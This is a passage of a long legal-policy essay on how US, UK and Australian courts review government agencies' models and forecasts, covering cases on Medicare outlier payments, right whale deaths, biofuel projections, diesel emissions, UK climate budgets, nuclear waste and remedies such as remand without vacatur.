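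### Medicare's most expensive patients

Consistency between parties was the main problem in a dispute about Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. Medicare pays hospitals a flat amount for each patient, depending on the diagnosis. If treating a patient costs far more, the hospital gets an extra "outlier" payment of 80 per cent of the cost above a threshold. The Department of Health and Human Services sets the threshold in advance each year so that these payments will come to about 5 per cent of the total.

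The department did not know what each patient's treatment cost, so it estimated the cost by multiplying the hospital's charges by the ratio of costs to charges in the hospital's older accounts. Some hospitals exploited the delay by raising their charges before the ratio caught up. Suppose the flat payment is $20,000 and the threshold is $31,000, so extra payments start when the estimated cost exceeds $51,000. A hospital with a ratio of 0.5 that charges $100,000 has an estimated cost of $50,000 and gets no extra payment. If it doubles its charge for the same treatment while the ratio is still 0.5, the estimated cost rises to $100,000, and it receives 80 per cent of the $49,000 excess, or $39,200.

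The department then forecast the following year's costs from data that included the inflated charges. The forecast overestimated the number of expensive patients, so the department needed a higher threshold to stay within its target. Hospitals that had not inflated their charges received less for patients who really were expensive.

In 2003 the department identified 123 hospitals that appeared to have done this, but it corrected for only 50 of them when it set the 2004 threshold at $31,000. In *District Hospital Partners v. Burwell* (2015), the D.C. Circuit told the department to explain how it had treated the other 73, and whether it had corrected for their data in some other way. The court did not say that the threshold was too high. The department might have had a good reason to treat the two groups differently, but it had not given one.

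Other hospitals challenged a decade of thresholds in *Banner Health v. Price* (2017). The same court rejected most of their arguments but again asked for a better explanation of some calculations from the mid-2000s. The department's own earlier finding about the 123 hospitals was the strongest evidence against it, as FERC's list of defects was against FERC.

### Benchmarking Australia's power networks

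None of these American judges would say what the right price was. Until 2017, Australian electricity networks could take that question to a specialist body, the Australian Competition Tribunal, by appealing against decisions of the Australian Energy Regulator. A judge sat on the tribunal with members who had experience in fields such as economics and business. The tribunal could correct errors of fact and unreasonable uses of discretion if that would lead to a better decision for consumers in the long term.

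In 2015 the regulator cut what networks in New South Wales and Canberra could charge for their running costs. It relied on a statistical model that estimated how much an efficient network would spend, given its customer numbers, line length and peak demand. If a network spends $100 million a year and the model's estimate is $70 million, the regulator has to decide how much of the $30 million gap is waste and how much comes from things the model leaves out, such as difficult terrain.

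Australia had only 13 such networks, too few for a reliable estimate, so the regulator's consultants added networks from New Zealand and Ontario. This made the estimate more precise, but the comparison became less fair because a network in Ontario has different weather, accounting rules and responsibilities. The regulator adjusted for local conditions, but the companies argued that the adjustments were not enough.

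In February 2016 the tribunal found that the regulator had relied too heavily on this one model. It told the regulator to use a wider range of models, compare the companies with other Australian networks, and examine their actual spending plans from the bottom up. An American court might have sent the decision back for a better explanation, but it would have been very unlikely to prescribe the evidence in such detail.

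The regulator asked the Full Federal Court to overturn the tribunal's ruling. In May 2017 the court upheld the tribunal on running costs and the cost of debt, but ruled for the regulator on the value of tax credits to shareholders. The judges reviewed whether the tribunal had made a legal error and did not decide how efficient the networks were.

Specialist review gave companies a chance to correct a bad model, but it also gave them a reason to contest every input that might increase their revenue. The government argued that the networks were using appeals to raise prices, and in October 2017 Parliament abolished the tribunal's power to hear them. The networks can still go to the Federal Court, but only to argue that the regulator acted unlawfully.

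## Admitting uncertainty without tilting the estimate

Price regulators have to pick one figure from a range, as do other agencies when a result depends on something nobody has measured. In the smokestack example, the factory failed with a vertical spread of 50 metres and passed with 40. If the engineers can't say which spread is right, the agency could publish both results and explain its choice. It could use 50 metres because its statute requires a margin of safety. Or it could use 40 metres because the town wants the factory, and publish only that result.

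Courts expect agencies to admit important uncertainties, as Judge Wald's opinion in *Sierra Club v. Costle* shows. They let an agency lean towards caution if its statute provides for it. They have overturned decisions in which an agency leaned towards a result it wanted, but they can usually detect this only if somebody wrote down the motive or measurements exposed the bias.

### Disclosing what a model leaves out

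*Lands Council v. Powell* (2005) concerned a model the US Forest Service had used to predict how much sediment a logging project in Idaho would wash into streams. The model left out some relevant causes of erosion. The Service knew this but did not say so in its environmental impact statement, and admitted it only after critics appealed to the agency. The Ninth Circuit held that the statement itself had to disclose the model's relevant shortcomings.

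The same court narrowed this duty three years later. The Service planned to log 3,829 acres selectively in the same group of forests, partly to restore the open woodland that existed before people suppressed natural fires. The plan included 277 acres of old growth, where loggers would thin the younger trees and leave the oldest. Environmental groups argued that the Service had neither shown that the thinned stands would still suit the flammulated owl nor discussed its uncertainty about this. According to ELR's *Lands Council v. McNair* (2007), a three-judge panel thought the groups would probably win, because the Service had failed to prove that its method was reliable.

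Eleven judges reheard the case and reversed that ruling. In *Lands Council v. McNair*, Smith (2008) wrote that the groups wanted the court to "act as a panel of scientists" and make the agency explain "every possible scientific uncertainty". An agency still has to respond when outsiders raise a significant uncertainty and reasonably support it.

The two decisions are compatible if *Powell* covers known defects in a model and *McNair* covers general doubts about the science. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, and *McNair* relies more on critics to raise problems. That works for doubts about owls, which outside biologists can raise just as well as the agency's own, but it works badly when only the agency's staff know about a gap in a model's code.

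### Forty-six whales

The National Marine Fisheries Service admitted its uncertainty about whale deaths, then resolved it in one direction. The Service licenses fishing in US federal waters. Under the Endangered Species Act, it must also use the best available data to write an opinion on whether a fishery is "not likely" to jeopardise a protected species. North Atlantic right whales peaked at almost 500 in 2011, then fell to about 368. Most die when ships hit them or they get tangled in fishing gear.

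Ginsburg (2023), in *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service*, described how the Service estimated the number of deaths caused by the lobster fishery and the related Jonah crab fishery:

1. It counted the documented cases. Between 2010 and 2018, only two deaths (or injuries serious enough to count as deaths) came from gear known to be American. In most cases nobody could tell which country the gear came from.
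2. It added deaths that nobody saw. A study had estimated that people document fewer than half of whale carcasses. The Service inferred that entanglement causes a disproportionate share of the unseen deaths, because whales that stay entangled for a long time may lose buoyancy and sink.
3. It assigned half of the deaths of unknown origin, and half of the unseen deaths, to US fisheries.
4. It concluded that the two fisheries kill about 46 whales a decade, an eighth of the population.

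Ginsburg called this a "staggering departure" from the two documented deaths. The comparison is a little unfair, because those two include only deaths that somebody both saw and traced. But it shows how much the estimate depended on the third step. Nearly all of the 46 came from deaths that were unseen or of unknown origin, so assigning a quarter of those deaths to US fisheries would have cut the estimate roughly in half.

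Little evidence supported the equal split. Most of the recent deaths of known origin happened in Canada. The whales had moved north after the Gulf of Maine warmed and their food became scarcer, and Canada had done little to survey the Gulf of St. Lawrence before 2017. The data might therefore understate Canada's share, though Ginsburg accepted that they could also overstate it.

The Service tilted other estimates in the same direction. To estimate how often whales get entangled, it used a study of scars instead of confirmed cases, and so concluded that federal fisheries entangle more than 9 per cent of the whales each year. It also used worst-case values to project the population over five decades, and wrote that the results "very likely overestimate the likelihood of a declining population".

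The Service said Congress had left it no choice, and cited a 1979 committee report about giving "the benefit of the doubt to the species". The D.C. Circuit held that a committee report is not law and that the Act did not authorise worst-case assumptions. The Act's test is what is "likely", which the court read as more likely than not. Before 1979 the Act required agencies not to jeopardise a species at all, and the Supreme Court had stopped work on a $100 million dam to save a three-inch fish. Congress then softened the wording. When Congress wants caution, it says so explicitly, as in the Clean Air Act, which requires air quality standards with "an adequate margin of safety".

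Ginsburg also pointed out that worst cases exist on every side. The first set of fishing restrictions would cost lobstermen $50 million to $90 million over six years, and a permanent closure could destroy thousands of jobs.

Ginsburg promised deference to predictions that rest on accepted scientific techniques, so Allan overstates the decision's effect in *Turning Tides* by arguing that it stops the Service from using predictive models to assess the danger to a species. A better criticism is that the Service must disregard an effect when it can't make a reasoned prediction about it. Ginsburg based this requirement on the Service's own regulations, which count only effects that are "reasonably certain to occur". He thought such cases would be rare, but treating an unknown number of deaths as zero also tilts the estimate, this time in favour of the fishery.

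The court cancelled the opinion for the two fisheries and left the fishing restrictions in force. It could not tell what share the Service would have chosen without a general preference for the whales, and it did not say that half was wrong.

The Ninth Circuit had been more lenient under the same Act in *San Luis & Delta-Mendota Water Authority v. Jewell* (2014). Pumps that send water from northern to southern California kill delta smelt, a small protected fish. To limit the pumping, the US Fish and Wildlife Service looked at how many smelt ended up at the pumps at different rates of flow, without adjusting the counts for the size of the population. A hundred dead smelt are 1 per cent of a population of 10,000 but 10 per cent of one of 1,000, so adjusted counts would arguably have given a better idea of the harm. The agency also compared a simulation of future water conditions with a record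 of past ones, so part of the difference might have come from the simulation. The court upheld both choices because the agency had given technical reasons for them and the judges would not choose between imperfect methods.

### Fuel that nobody made

The Service in *Maine Lobstermen's* tilted its estimate because it thought the law required it to, but EPA tilted its estimate of cellulosic biofuel production because it wanted a new industry to grow. Cellulosic biofuel comes from switchgrass and farm waste, and nobody made it commercially when Congress ordered fuel companies in 2007 to start buying it. Congress set rising yearly targets but told EPA to lower them to the "projected volume" if production was going to fall short. EPA had to base its projection on an estimate from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy forecaster.

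| Millions of gallons | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress's target (ethanol equivalent) | 100 | 250 | 500 |
| EIA's forecast | 5.0 | 3.9 | 6.9 |
| EPA's forecast | 5.0 | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| Actual production | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

The last figure, 22,000 gallons, comes from Open Legal Blog Archive's *DC Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on Biofuels Targets* (2013). EPA's forecast for 2012 was almost 400 times too high. Refiners complained that they had to pay for fuel that did not exist.

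In *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Williams, 2013), the D.C. Circuit held that a projection must take "neutral aim at accuracy". EPA lost because it said it was balancing uncertainty against "the objective of promoting growth in the industry". The court found most of EPA's method acceptable. EPA relied on the start-up dates that plant owners expected, whereas EIA had assumed that a new plant would run at 25 per cent of capacity in its first year. The owners had been badly wrong in 2011, but EIA also got much of its information from them, and the court would not fault EPA for listening to them with suitable caution.

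Williams defined a tilted method in a footnote as one designed so that the expected size of its overestimates exceeds that of its underestimates. If production is equally likely to be 4 million or 10 million gallons, a method designed to produce an estimate above 7 million is tilted.

| Forecast | Expected overestimate | Expected underestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 million | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 million |
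| 9 million | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 million | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 million |

Production will be either 4 million or 10 million, so the forecast of 7 million is certain to be wrong, but it is still neutral. The forecast of 9 million is tilted, even though it will be closer to the truth than 7 million half the time. Under this definition, a bad result does not prove that the method is bad, but repeated bad results can make it unreasonable to keep using it. Biofuel producers argued that the oil industry should have sued a year earlier, when EPA first used its approach. Williams answered that a method of prediction "can look more arbitrary the longer it is applied".

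EPA also relied on earlier cases, including *Costle*, in which courts had let it set standards that depended on future technology. In those cases, the companies under pressure could develop the technology themselves. Here, Williams summed up EPA's message to the biofuel makers as "If you fail, we'll fine your customers." Those customers were refiners, who could do little to help the biofuel makers succeed.

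### Diesel cars in the laboratory and on the road

The British government made the opposite mistake to the whale experts by assuming that a pollution problem was smaller than it was. The environment department estimated that nitrogen dioxide, much of it from diesel vehicles, had an effect on mortality equivalent to about 23,500 deaths a year in the UK. EU law limited the gas and required any country over the limit to adopt a plan that would keep the period of excess pollution "as short as possible". In 2015 the Supreme Court ordered the government to write a new plan, which the environmental law group ClientEarth then challenged.

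The government estimated traffic emissions with COPERT, a software tool used across Europe. COPERT already allowed for the gap between laboratory tests and real driving, and assumed that diesel cars built to the newest standard, Euro 6, would emit 2.8 times the legal limit. But a company that tested about 80 of these cars in real urban driving found about 4.5 times the limit, and the European Commission reported an average of four. How many of the 43 British zones would still be over the air quality limit in 2020 depended heavily on this multiple.

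| Emissions of Euro 6 diesel cars | Zones over the limit in 2020 |
|---|---|
| 2.8 times the legal limit (used in the plan) | 8 |
| 4 times (from a Cabinet briefing) | 23 |
| 5 times (from a test by the government's consultants) | 30 |

The government warned in its technical report that COPERT might underestimate emissions and that as many as 22 more zones could then fail, but it still designed the plan around the lower figure. Emails disclosed in the case showed that officials knew which direction the error was probably in. One economist wrote that "the vast majority of the uncertainty lies on one side", and a note to ministers described the forecasts as the department's "most optimistic projections".

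Garnham (2016), in *ClientEarth v Secretary of State for the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs*, held that a government with a duty to ensure a result must take steps that make it "not just possible, but likely". The government's air quality plan would work only if very optimistic forecasts proved right and the newer evidence proved wrong. He gave no weight to the wide use of COPERT, a vehicle emissions model, in Europe, because other countries' neglect of its weaknesses did not make its figures any better.

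The government had also modelled only every fifth year, so it aimed for 2020 without checking whether 2018 was achievable. It defended this partly by citing the cost of yearly figures, which its witness put at £50,000. Because people replace old cars with cleaner ones, a later target date also made the problem look smaller and required fewer measures. Garnham accepted five-year steps for routine monitoring, but not for an urgent plan to end a breach of the law. He cancelled the plan. The government published its third attempt in July 2017, according to a later judgment.

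### Climate policies that all succeed

In two later cases, the English High Court looked at what a minister knew about the uncertainty in his own department's figures. The Climate Change Act 2008 limits the UK's greenhouse gas emissions through five-year budgets, and the minister must prepare policies that he considers will enable the country to meet those budgets. The sixth budget allows 965 million tonnes between 2033 and 2037, which is 78 per cent below 1990 levels.

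In 2021 officials calculated that the government's policies would deliver 95 per cent of the cuts needed for that budget. They expected policies they could not yet quantify to provide the rest. Holgate (2022), in *Friends of the Earth Limited v Secretary of State for Business*, held that the figures did not have to add up to 100 per cent. But the department had calculated how much each policy would contribute, and officials had not given the minister those figures or told him which policies would fill the gap. Without this information he could not judge the risk of missing the target, and the Act makes that judgment his responsibility, not his officials'. The report to Parliament had also left out the 5 per cent shortfall.

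The government tried again in March 2023. It forecast emissions of 1,958 million tonnes for the period without further action, so it needed to save another 993 million. Officials told the minister that the policies they could quantify would provide 97 per cent of the savings needed, assuming the whole package was "delivered in full". They advised that it was reasonable to expect this.

Their earlier documents expressed much less confidence. A chart from the previous autumn showed medium confidence or better for only just over half of the savings. The environment department had described its figures as generally "maximum feasible savings rather than a likely scenario".

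Adding up the full savings of policies that might fail overstates the expected total. Suppose ten independent policies would each save 100 million tonnes if they worked, and each has an 80 per cent chance of working. Their full savings add up to 1,000 million tonnes, but the expected saving is 800 million, and the chance that all ten work is about 11 per cent.

A senior official told the court that the advice meant some policies would save less than planned and others more, leaving the total the same. But Sheldon (2024), in *Friends of the Earth v Secretary of State for Energy Security*, found that an ordinary reader would have understood it to mean that every policy would succeed. The government's lawyer accepted that this would not happen, so the minister's decision was irrational. Even if the minister had read the advice as the official did, the decision was unlawful. Nothing in his papers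 showed which policies might fall short or by how much, so he could not judge whether the others would make up the difference.

The official had objected that measuring the risk to every policy would be extraordinarily complex. Sheldon answered that only the riskiest policies needed more work, and that officials could have given the minister one forecast adjusted for likely failures and another that allowed for policies doing better than expected. He did not decide which forecast was right, and said that courts should review such predictions with a light touch. He also held that the government did not have to publish the risks to each policy in its report to Parliament. The court gave the government until October 2025 to publish a revised plan, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *R(Friends of the Earth Ltd) v Secretary of State for Energy Security*.

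### Are the decisions consistent?

Much of the difference between these cases comes from the wording of the laws.

| Words in the law | What the court took them to require |
|---|---|
| "not likely to jeopardize" (Endangered Species Act) | A prediction of what will more likely than not happen |
| "projected volume" (US biofuel law) | A forecast that leans neither way |
| "adequate margin of safety" (Clean Air Act) | Caution when the evidence is uncertain |
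| "as short as possible" (EU air quality law) | Measures that will probably work |
| "must be such as to contribute to sustainable development" (Climate Change Act) | More certainty than "likely" |

The last row comes from another part of the 2024 climate case. The government's plan said its overall contribution to sustainable development was "likely to be positive". Sheldon read "likely" as a greater than even chance and ruled against the minister on this point because the Act required more certainty than that.

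Although the whale decision rejected a pessimistic assumption and the diesel decision an optimistic one, both courts wanted the government to work with likely outcomes. In both cases, the government's own documents showed that it had used something else. The duties still differ slightly. A clean-air plan built on the middle estimate has only about an even chance of success, so a government that must make success likely has to plan for somewhat worse conditions than that estimate. The whale experts are not allowed to add a similar margin.

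The cases are harder to reconcile on how agencies should handle missing evidence. The D.C. Circuit told the fisheries agency to disregard an effect it could not predict. The Ninth Circuit, in the case about the Liberty oil field, told the offshore drilling agency to estimate the effect on foreign oil consumption or explain properly why it couldn't. The consequences may justify some of this difference, because a finding that a fishery jeopardises a species can close the fishery, while an environmental impact statement only informs a decision.

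These decisions also give agencies a reason to say less, and an agency that wants to tilt an estimate could learn from them to do it without saying so. EPA would probably have won if it had given only its technical reasons and never mentioned growth. The fisheries agency might have kept its equal split of the whale deaths if it had defended the split on the evidence without announcing a preference for the species. In *Jewell*, the court upheld the choice of raw counts because the agency defended it as a matter of method.

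Critics can still catch a hidden tilt if the forecasts keep erring in the same direction, as EPA's biofuel forecasts did. But that takes years, and nobody will know until after 2037 whether Britain's climate policies have cut emissions as much as ministers expected. Until then, the best evidence is what officials told one another. The British government disclosed documents recording those exchanges in both the diesel and the climate cases, but American agencies can often withhold such documents as internal deliberations.

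## How far judges defer, and what happens when an agency loses

If an agency has disclosed its model, explained it and admitted its weaknesses, American courts normally let its conclusion stand even when the judges doubt it. The strongest statement of that deference comes from a 1983 Supreme Court case about nuclear waste.

### Waste that would never leak

Before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a reactor, it must consider the environmental effects of producing the fuel and disposing of the waste. To avoid arguing about these effects for every reactor, the Commission put standard figures in a table called Table S-3 and told its licensing boards to use them. The original table had no figure for the long-term storage of the most dangerous waste because, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained, the Commission's staff believed that somebody would develop a way to isolate it.

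In 1977 the Commission made explicit its "zero-release" assumption that the waste would stay in a federal repository and have no effect on the environment. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Baltimore G. & E. Co. v. NRDC*, the Commission admitted that the risk of a leak was uncertain but suggested that research would soon resolve most of the uncertainty.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged the table, and in 1982 the D.C. Circuit ruled in its favour. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed 8–0 in June 1983. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that zero was only one figure in a table that exaggerated other effects. The table assumed, for example, that the containers would corrode before the repository was sealed and that all the radioactive gases in the fuel would escape. She added that the Commission had discussed the uncertainty openly and was making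 predictions at the frontiers of science, where judges should defer most.

O'Connor's point about the other figures is sound only if they are exaggerated by at least as much as the leak that the table leaves out, and nobody could calculate the leak. The Court did not check whether the exaggerations made up for it, because its "only task", according to the U.S. Supreme Court's official report, was to determine whether the Commission had considered the relevant factors and connected the facts to its choice.

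The Court decided *State Farm* eighteen days after *Baltimore Gas*, and the car-safety agency lost because it had never discussed requiring airbags alone. EPA also lost, despite *Baltimore Gas*, when it used an untested model on Lake Erie and when it treated a solid as a gas. Judges defer to an agency's explanation, so deference helps little when the agency gives none.

Case (1982), a lawyer with a physics degree, had taken nearly the opposite view a year before *Baltimore Gas*. He argued in *Problems in Judicial Review Arising From the Use of Computer Models* that judges reviewing a model should sometimes defer less, and even substitute their own judgment on points that do not involve policy. He noted that some courts had already hired their own experts or asked the parties for a joint technical appendix.

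### Deference on the meaning of statutes

From 1984 to 2024, US courts also deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes, as the Supreme Court did in the case about telephone lines. The Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), after herring fishermen objected to paying for government observers on their boats. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They still defer to agencies on facts and policy, and Congress can still leave a choice to an agency, for instance by telling it to do what is "appropriate".

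The change matters most for models when a statute dictates part of the calculation. The No Surprises Act protects patients from large bills when a doctor outside their insurer's network treats them. The doctor and the insurer have to settle the bill between themselves, and the median rate in the insurer's contracts for the same service is important in that dispute. In 2021 three federal departments told insurers to count every rate in their contracts toward the median. Those contracts contain very low "ghost rates" for services the doctors never provide, because insurers send doctors standard price lists and doctors negotiate only the prices they expect to use.

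Suppose five surgeons who perform an operation have negotiated rates of $260, $280, $300, $320 and $340. The median is $300. If the insurer also counts four doctors who never perform the operation and left the listed price at $50, the median falls to $260. With six such doctors, it falls to $50.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, rejected this method in August 2026 in *Texas Medical Association v. United States Department of Health and Human Services*. It held that the Act covers only services "provided by a provider", so the departments had put the wrong data into the calculation. The judges needed no statistics to decide this, but they cited the number of arbitrations, 84 times what the departments had expected, as a sign that the medians were too low. That number doesn't show how much of the increase came from ghost rates.

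Judges who read a statute for themselves can still disagree. A smaller panel of the same court had ruled for the departments in October 2024, according to Sidley (2026), the law firm that represented the doctors.

### Environmental studies after *Seven County*

The Supreme Court has become more deferential to agencies on environmental impact statements. The Surface Transportation Board approved an 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The D.C. Circuit held that the Board should have looked harder at the effects of extra drilling in the basin and extra refining elsewhere. In May 2025 the Supreme Court reversed 8–0, holding that the Board did not have to study projects separate in time and place from the railway (Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025)).

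Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of the eight justices (law firm Hogan Lovells), held that courts owe an agency "substantial deference" on the scope and content of its study. That deference covers the agency's predictions and scientific judgments (law firm Fredrikson). Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified the old standard or created a new one.

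The ruling probably gives more protection to an agency that leaves a distant effect out of its model than to one that models the effect badly. When the Bureau of Land Management approved the Wyoming coal leases, it forecast what other mines would supply, and its forecast contradicted basic economics. Even after the ruling, a court could find that forecast arbitrary. Agencies therefore have a reason to treat an effect that is awkward to estimate as part of a separate project.

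### What two surveys of decisions found

Supreme Court opinions set out how lower courts should review a model, but they do not show how those courts do it in practice. McGarity and Wagner's thirty-year survey of EPA cases, done at the request of the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, covers only models that predict something about the natural world. It excludes economic models and uses few cases about other agencies. McGarity and Wagner concluded that judges accept simple models and imperfect data, do not expect an agency to keep up with every new figure, and prefer consistency but do not require it. They also found a few outlier opinions in which judges second-guessed policy choices. They considered these opinions unfortunate but unavoidable.

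*Rethinking Judicial Review of Expert Agencies* (Fisher, Pascual and Wagner, 2015) covers every court opinion on the science behind EPA's national air quality standards, starting in the 1970s. Earlier scholars had mixed cases from many agencies and mostly concluded that courts accepted scientific judgments without examining them. In the early air quality cases, judges insisted on reviewing the science but admitted that they had no framework for doing so. Over the next two decades, EPA began to include in the record an account of how it would weigh the scientific studies. Judges then reviewed the science more rigorously because they could hold EPA to its own method.

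Fisher and colleagues call the courts a "necessary irritant" that encouraged EPA to improve. They describe this finding as preliminary and the air programme as a best case, because it has respected scientists and settled procedures. One of the three, Pascual, worked at EPA. The improvement came after the lawsuits, but that is weak evidence that the lawsuits caused it, since EPA's scientists and outside advisers might have developed better methods anyway.

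A June 2026 ruling on soot fits their account well. EPA limits the yearly average of fine particles in the air. In 2020 it kept the limit at 12 micrograms per cubic metre, and in 2024, under a new president, it lowered the limit to 9. Both decisions relied on studies that compared people's health with the average pollution where they lived, but EPA used the studies differently each time.

| | 2020 | 2024 |
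|---|---|---|
| Figure that EPA took from the studies | The average of their mean pollution levels | The lowest mean level in the key US studies |
| That figure, in micrograms | 13.5 | 9.3 |
| EPA's limit | 12 | 9 |

Industry groups and Republican-led states sued. In November 2025, after another change of president, EPA sided with them and asked the court to cancel the agency's own rule. The D.C. Circuit refused in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). Judge Ginsburg used his own judgment, as *Loper Bright* requires, to decide that EPA could revise the limit without waiting for its five-yearly review. On the science, he applied "an extreme degree of deference". EPA had acknowledged its earlier approach and explained the change. It had new studies, and its advisory committee now agreed unanimously that 12 was too high. The court had also previously upheld the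 method of setting a limit just below the lowest mean. The challengers argued that the evidence supported a limit of 10, but Ginsburg replied that EPA's choice did not have to be the only reasonable one.

The court deferred to the reasons EPA published in 2024, not to what its lawyers argued in 2025. Harvard EELP's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* points out that having the court cancel the rule would have let the administration avoid the public procedure for repealing it. The ruling may still help EPA loosen the limit, because the agency can now revise a standard early without a full review, as a lawyer at Bracewell (2026) observed. The Kentucky Attorney General has asked the Supreme Court to take the case.

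### Mistakes in both directions

Judges sometimes override an agency's policy choice when they think they are correcting its science. In 1982 the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned a foam insulation that gave off formaldehyde. It had estimated the cancer risk with a computer model, using a study in which 103 of 240 rats developed nasal cancer after breathing a high concentration of the gas. In *Gulf South Insulation v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), the Fifth Circuit cancelled the ban. It said 240 rats were too few for a precise estimate, because 20 more or fewer cancers would have changed the prediction drastically.

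If the true rate was 103 in 240, however, chance alone would produce a difference that large only about once in a hundred such experiments. The main uncertainty was whether people who breathe a little formaldehyde react like rats that breathe a lot, and how cautious to be about that is a policy question. The court had a stronger objection when it pointed out that many of the Commission's measurements came from homes whose owners had complained. McGarity and Wagner note that the Commission arguably also had a heavier burden of proof than EPA. In 2004 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified formaldehyde as a cause of cancer in humans, though that does not settle how dangerous the insulation was.

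Appeal courts elsewhere have reversed judges who they thought had gone too far. *Misunderstanding Models in Environmental and Public Health Regulation* (Wagner, Fisher and Pascual, 2010) cites an English ruling on crop spraying and an Australian one on animal quarantine. In both cases, the higher court took a very different approach to the risk assessment.

Courts have also upheld forecasts that proved badly wrong. In *Sierra Club v. Costle*, the court accepted EPA's forecasts of more than 520 gigawatts of coal-fired capacity in 1995 under either standard the agency compared, but the country had only a little over 300. That error was more than fifteen times the 12-gigawatt difference between the two forecasts. EPA may still have chosen the right standard, because overestimating demand raises both forecasts and can leave the difference between them roughly right. But its case for the sliding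 scale depended on how new plants would replace old ones, and utilities built far fewer new plants than it expected.

More than forty years after *Baltimore Gas*, the United States still has no permanent repository for waste from commercial reactors, although the Commission had expected one. Nobody can therefore test whether such a repository would leak. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit cancelled a later Commission decision on waste, partly because the Commission had not considered what would happen if nobody ever built a repository.

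Judges could hardly have caught these errors when they first reviewed the forecasts, so it is more useful to require agencies to revisit their rules later. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to review its air quality standards every five years, but many other rules stay in force long after the forecasts behind them are out of date.

### Does review make models worse?

Wagner and colleagues argue that policymakers, encouraged by legal doctrine, treat models as "answer machines". A model gives only a partial picture, and it is often more useful for showing how things are connected and what is unknown than for giving an answer. An agency that expects a lawsuit has little reason to correct this misunderstanding. In the smokestack example, "54 to 133, depending on how the plume spreads" is easier to challenge than "133 micrograms", which sounds like a fact. Models also tend to go unnoticed until something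 goes wrong. Officials who then discover how fragile a model is may reject all of it, including the useful parts.

Review may also discourage agencies from making rules. McGarity and Wagner cite a 1990 book about the car-safety agency in which Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst concluded that judges' demands for comprehensive reasons helped push the agency away from general safety standards and towards recalls of particular defective cars. Even when an agency wins, the process can take a great deal of time. The dispute over Table S-3 involved more than ten years of rulemaking and litigation, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1983).

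The case law answers part of the first complaint. EPA won in *Costle* although its Administrator had publicly expressed distrust of the model, and the Commission won in *Baltimore Gas* partly because it had discussed the uncertainty. Agencies that present a model as an answer machine therefore misjudge how courts treat admitted doubt, at least in the better decisions. But a lawyer advising an agency also has to plan for the outlying decisions.

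The answer on delay is less complete. The three departments issued their rule on doctors' bills without first asking for comments. They later argued that they had no practical way to find out which services each doctor provides, and the Fifth Circuit replied that they could have learned this from comments. Five years after the rule, insurers face a new calculation. Skipping comments lost more time than it saved, though Congress had given the departments only about six months to write the rule.

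Wagner, Fisher and Pascual wrote both the 2010 critique and the more hopeful 2015 study. The two are consistent if review improves models mainly where an agency has the staff and procedures to respond. A study of EPA's best programme can't show whether a weaker agency would learn from losing in court or just write fewer rules.

### Sending a rule back or cancelling it

When an agency loses, its rule may survive. The D.C. Circuit set out the usual test in *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993). The Commission charged its licence holders fees but exempted universities, partly because they could not pass the cost on to customers. A company that processed uranium said it couldn't either, and the Commission did not adequately explain why it treated the company differently. The court weighed two factors:

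- how serious the fault was, and therefore how much doubt it raised about whether the agency had chosen correctly; and
- how much disruption it would cause to cancel a rule that the agency might soon restore.

The Commission seemed able to fix its explanation, and if the court cancelled the fees, the Commission would have to refund money it might never recover. The court therefore ordered a remand without vacatur, which left the fees in force while the Commission reconsidered.

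Cancelling a rule can also hurt the people who wanted a stronger one. In July 2008 the D.C. Circuit cancelled EPA's Clean Air Interstate Rule, which limited pollution that drifts between states. That December it restored the rule until EPA could replace it, because even a flawed rule kept the air cleaner than none. The replacement did not take effect until 2015. Leaving a rule in force while the agency fixes it, called remand without vacatur, avoids a gap in protection but removes much of the pressure on the agency to finish the fix.

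Agencies often return with the same answer.

| Decision | Remedy | What the agency did next |
|---|---|---|
| Truck drivers' 11-hour limit (2007) | Cancelled | Adopted the limit again that December, with new reasons |
| Radio interference from power lines (2008) | Sent back, still in force | Released the studies and kept the 40 decibels in 2011 |
| Growth forecasts for power stations (2001) | Sent back | Kept the figures, explained them and won in 2004 |
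| Electricity returns in New England (2017) | Cancelled | Set a lower return nine years later |

These four cases are not a representative sample, but they show how limited the effect of a successful challenge to a model can be. A court that finds an agency's explanation inadequate has not found the result wrong. The Energy Department also kept its boiler standard after a remand, and lost it only because its second explanation was inadequate too.

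### The request to limit vacatur

The Fifth Circuit treats cancellation as the default remedy. In the case about doctors' bills, the departments warned that insurers would need considerable time to recalculate their rates and that patients could lose protection in the meantime. The court answered that the Administrative Procedure Act contains no "too-big-to-vacate principle" and that the departments could let insurers use the old rates until new ones were ready. The D.C. Circuit would have weighed that disruption before choosing a remedy.

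*Seven County* points towards the D.C. Circuit's approach. In that case, the Supreme Court recognised that a faulty environmental study does not always require a court to cancel the project, as Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision* explains. Marotta's *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County* suggests that the Court may have implicitly endorsed remand without vacatur, in which a court returns a decision to the agency but leaves it in force. The Court had never ruled on that practice.

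On 14 October 2026 the government asked the justices to go further and decide whether the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts cancel a rule for everyone, and if so, when (Supreme Court Report's *Department of Health and Human Services v. Texas Medical Association* (2026)). The doctors' response was due on 13 November, and the Court has not yet announced whether it will hear the case. Supreme Court Report, using its own statistical model, estimates a 76 per cent chance that it will.

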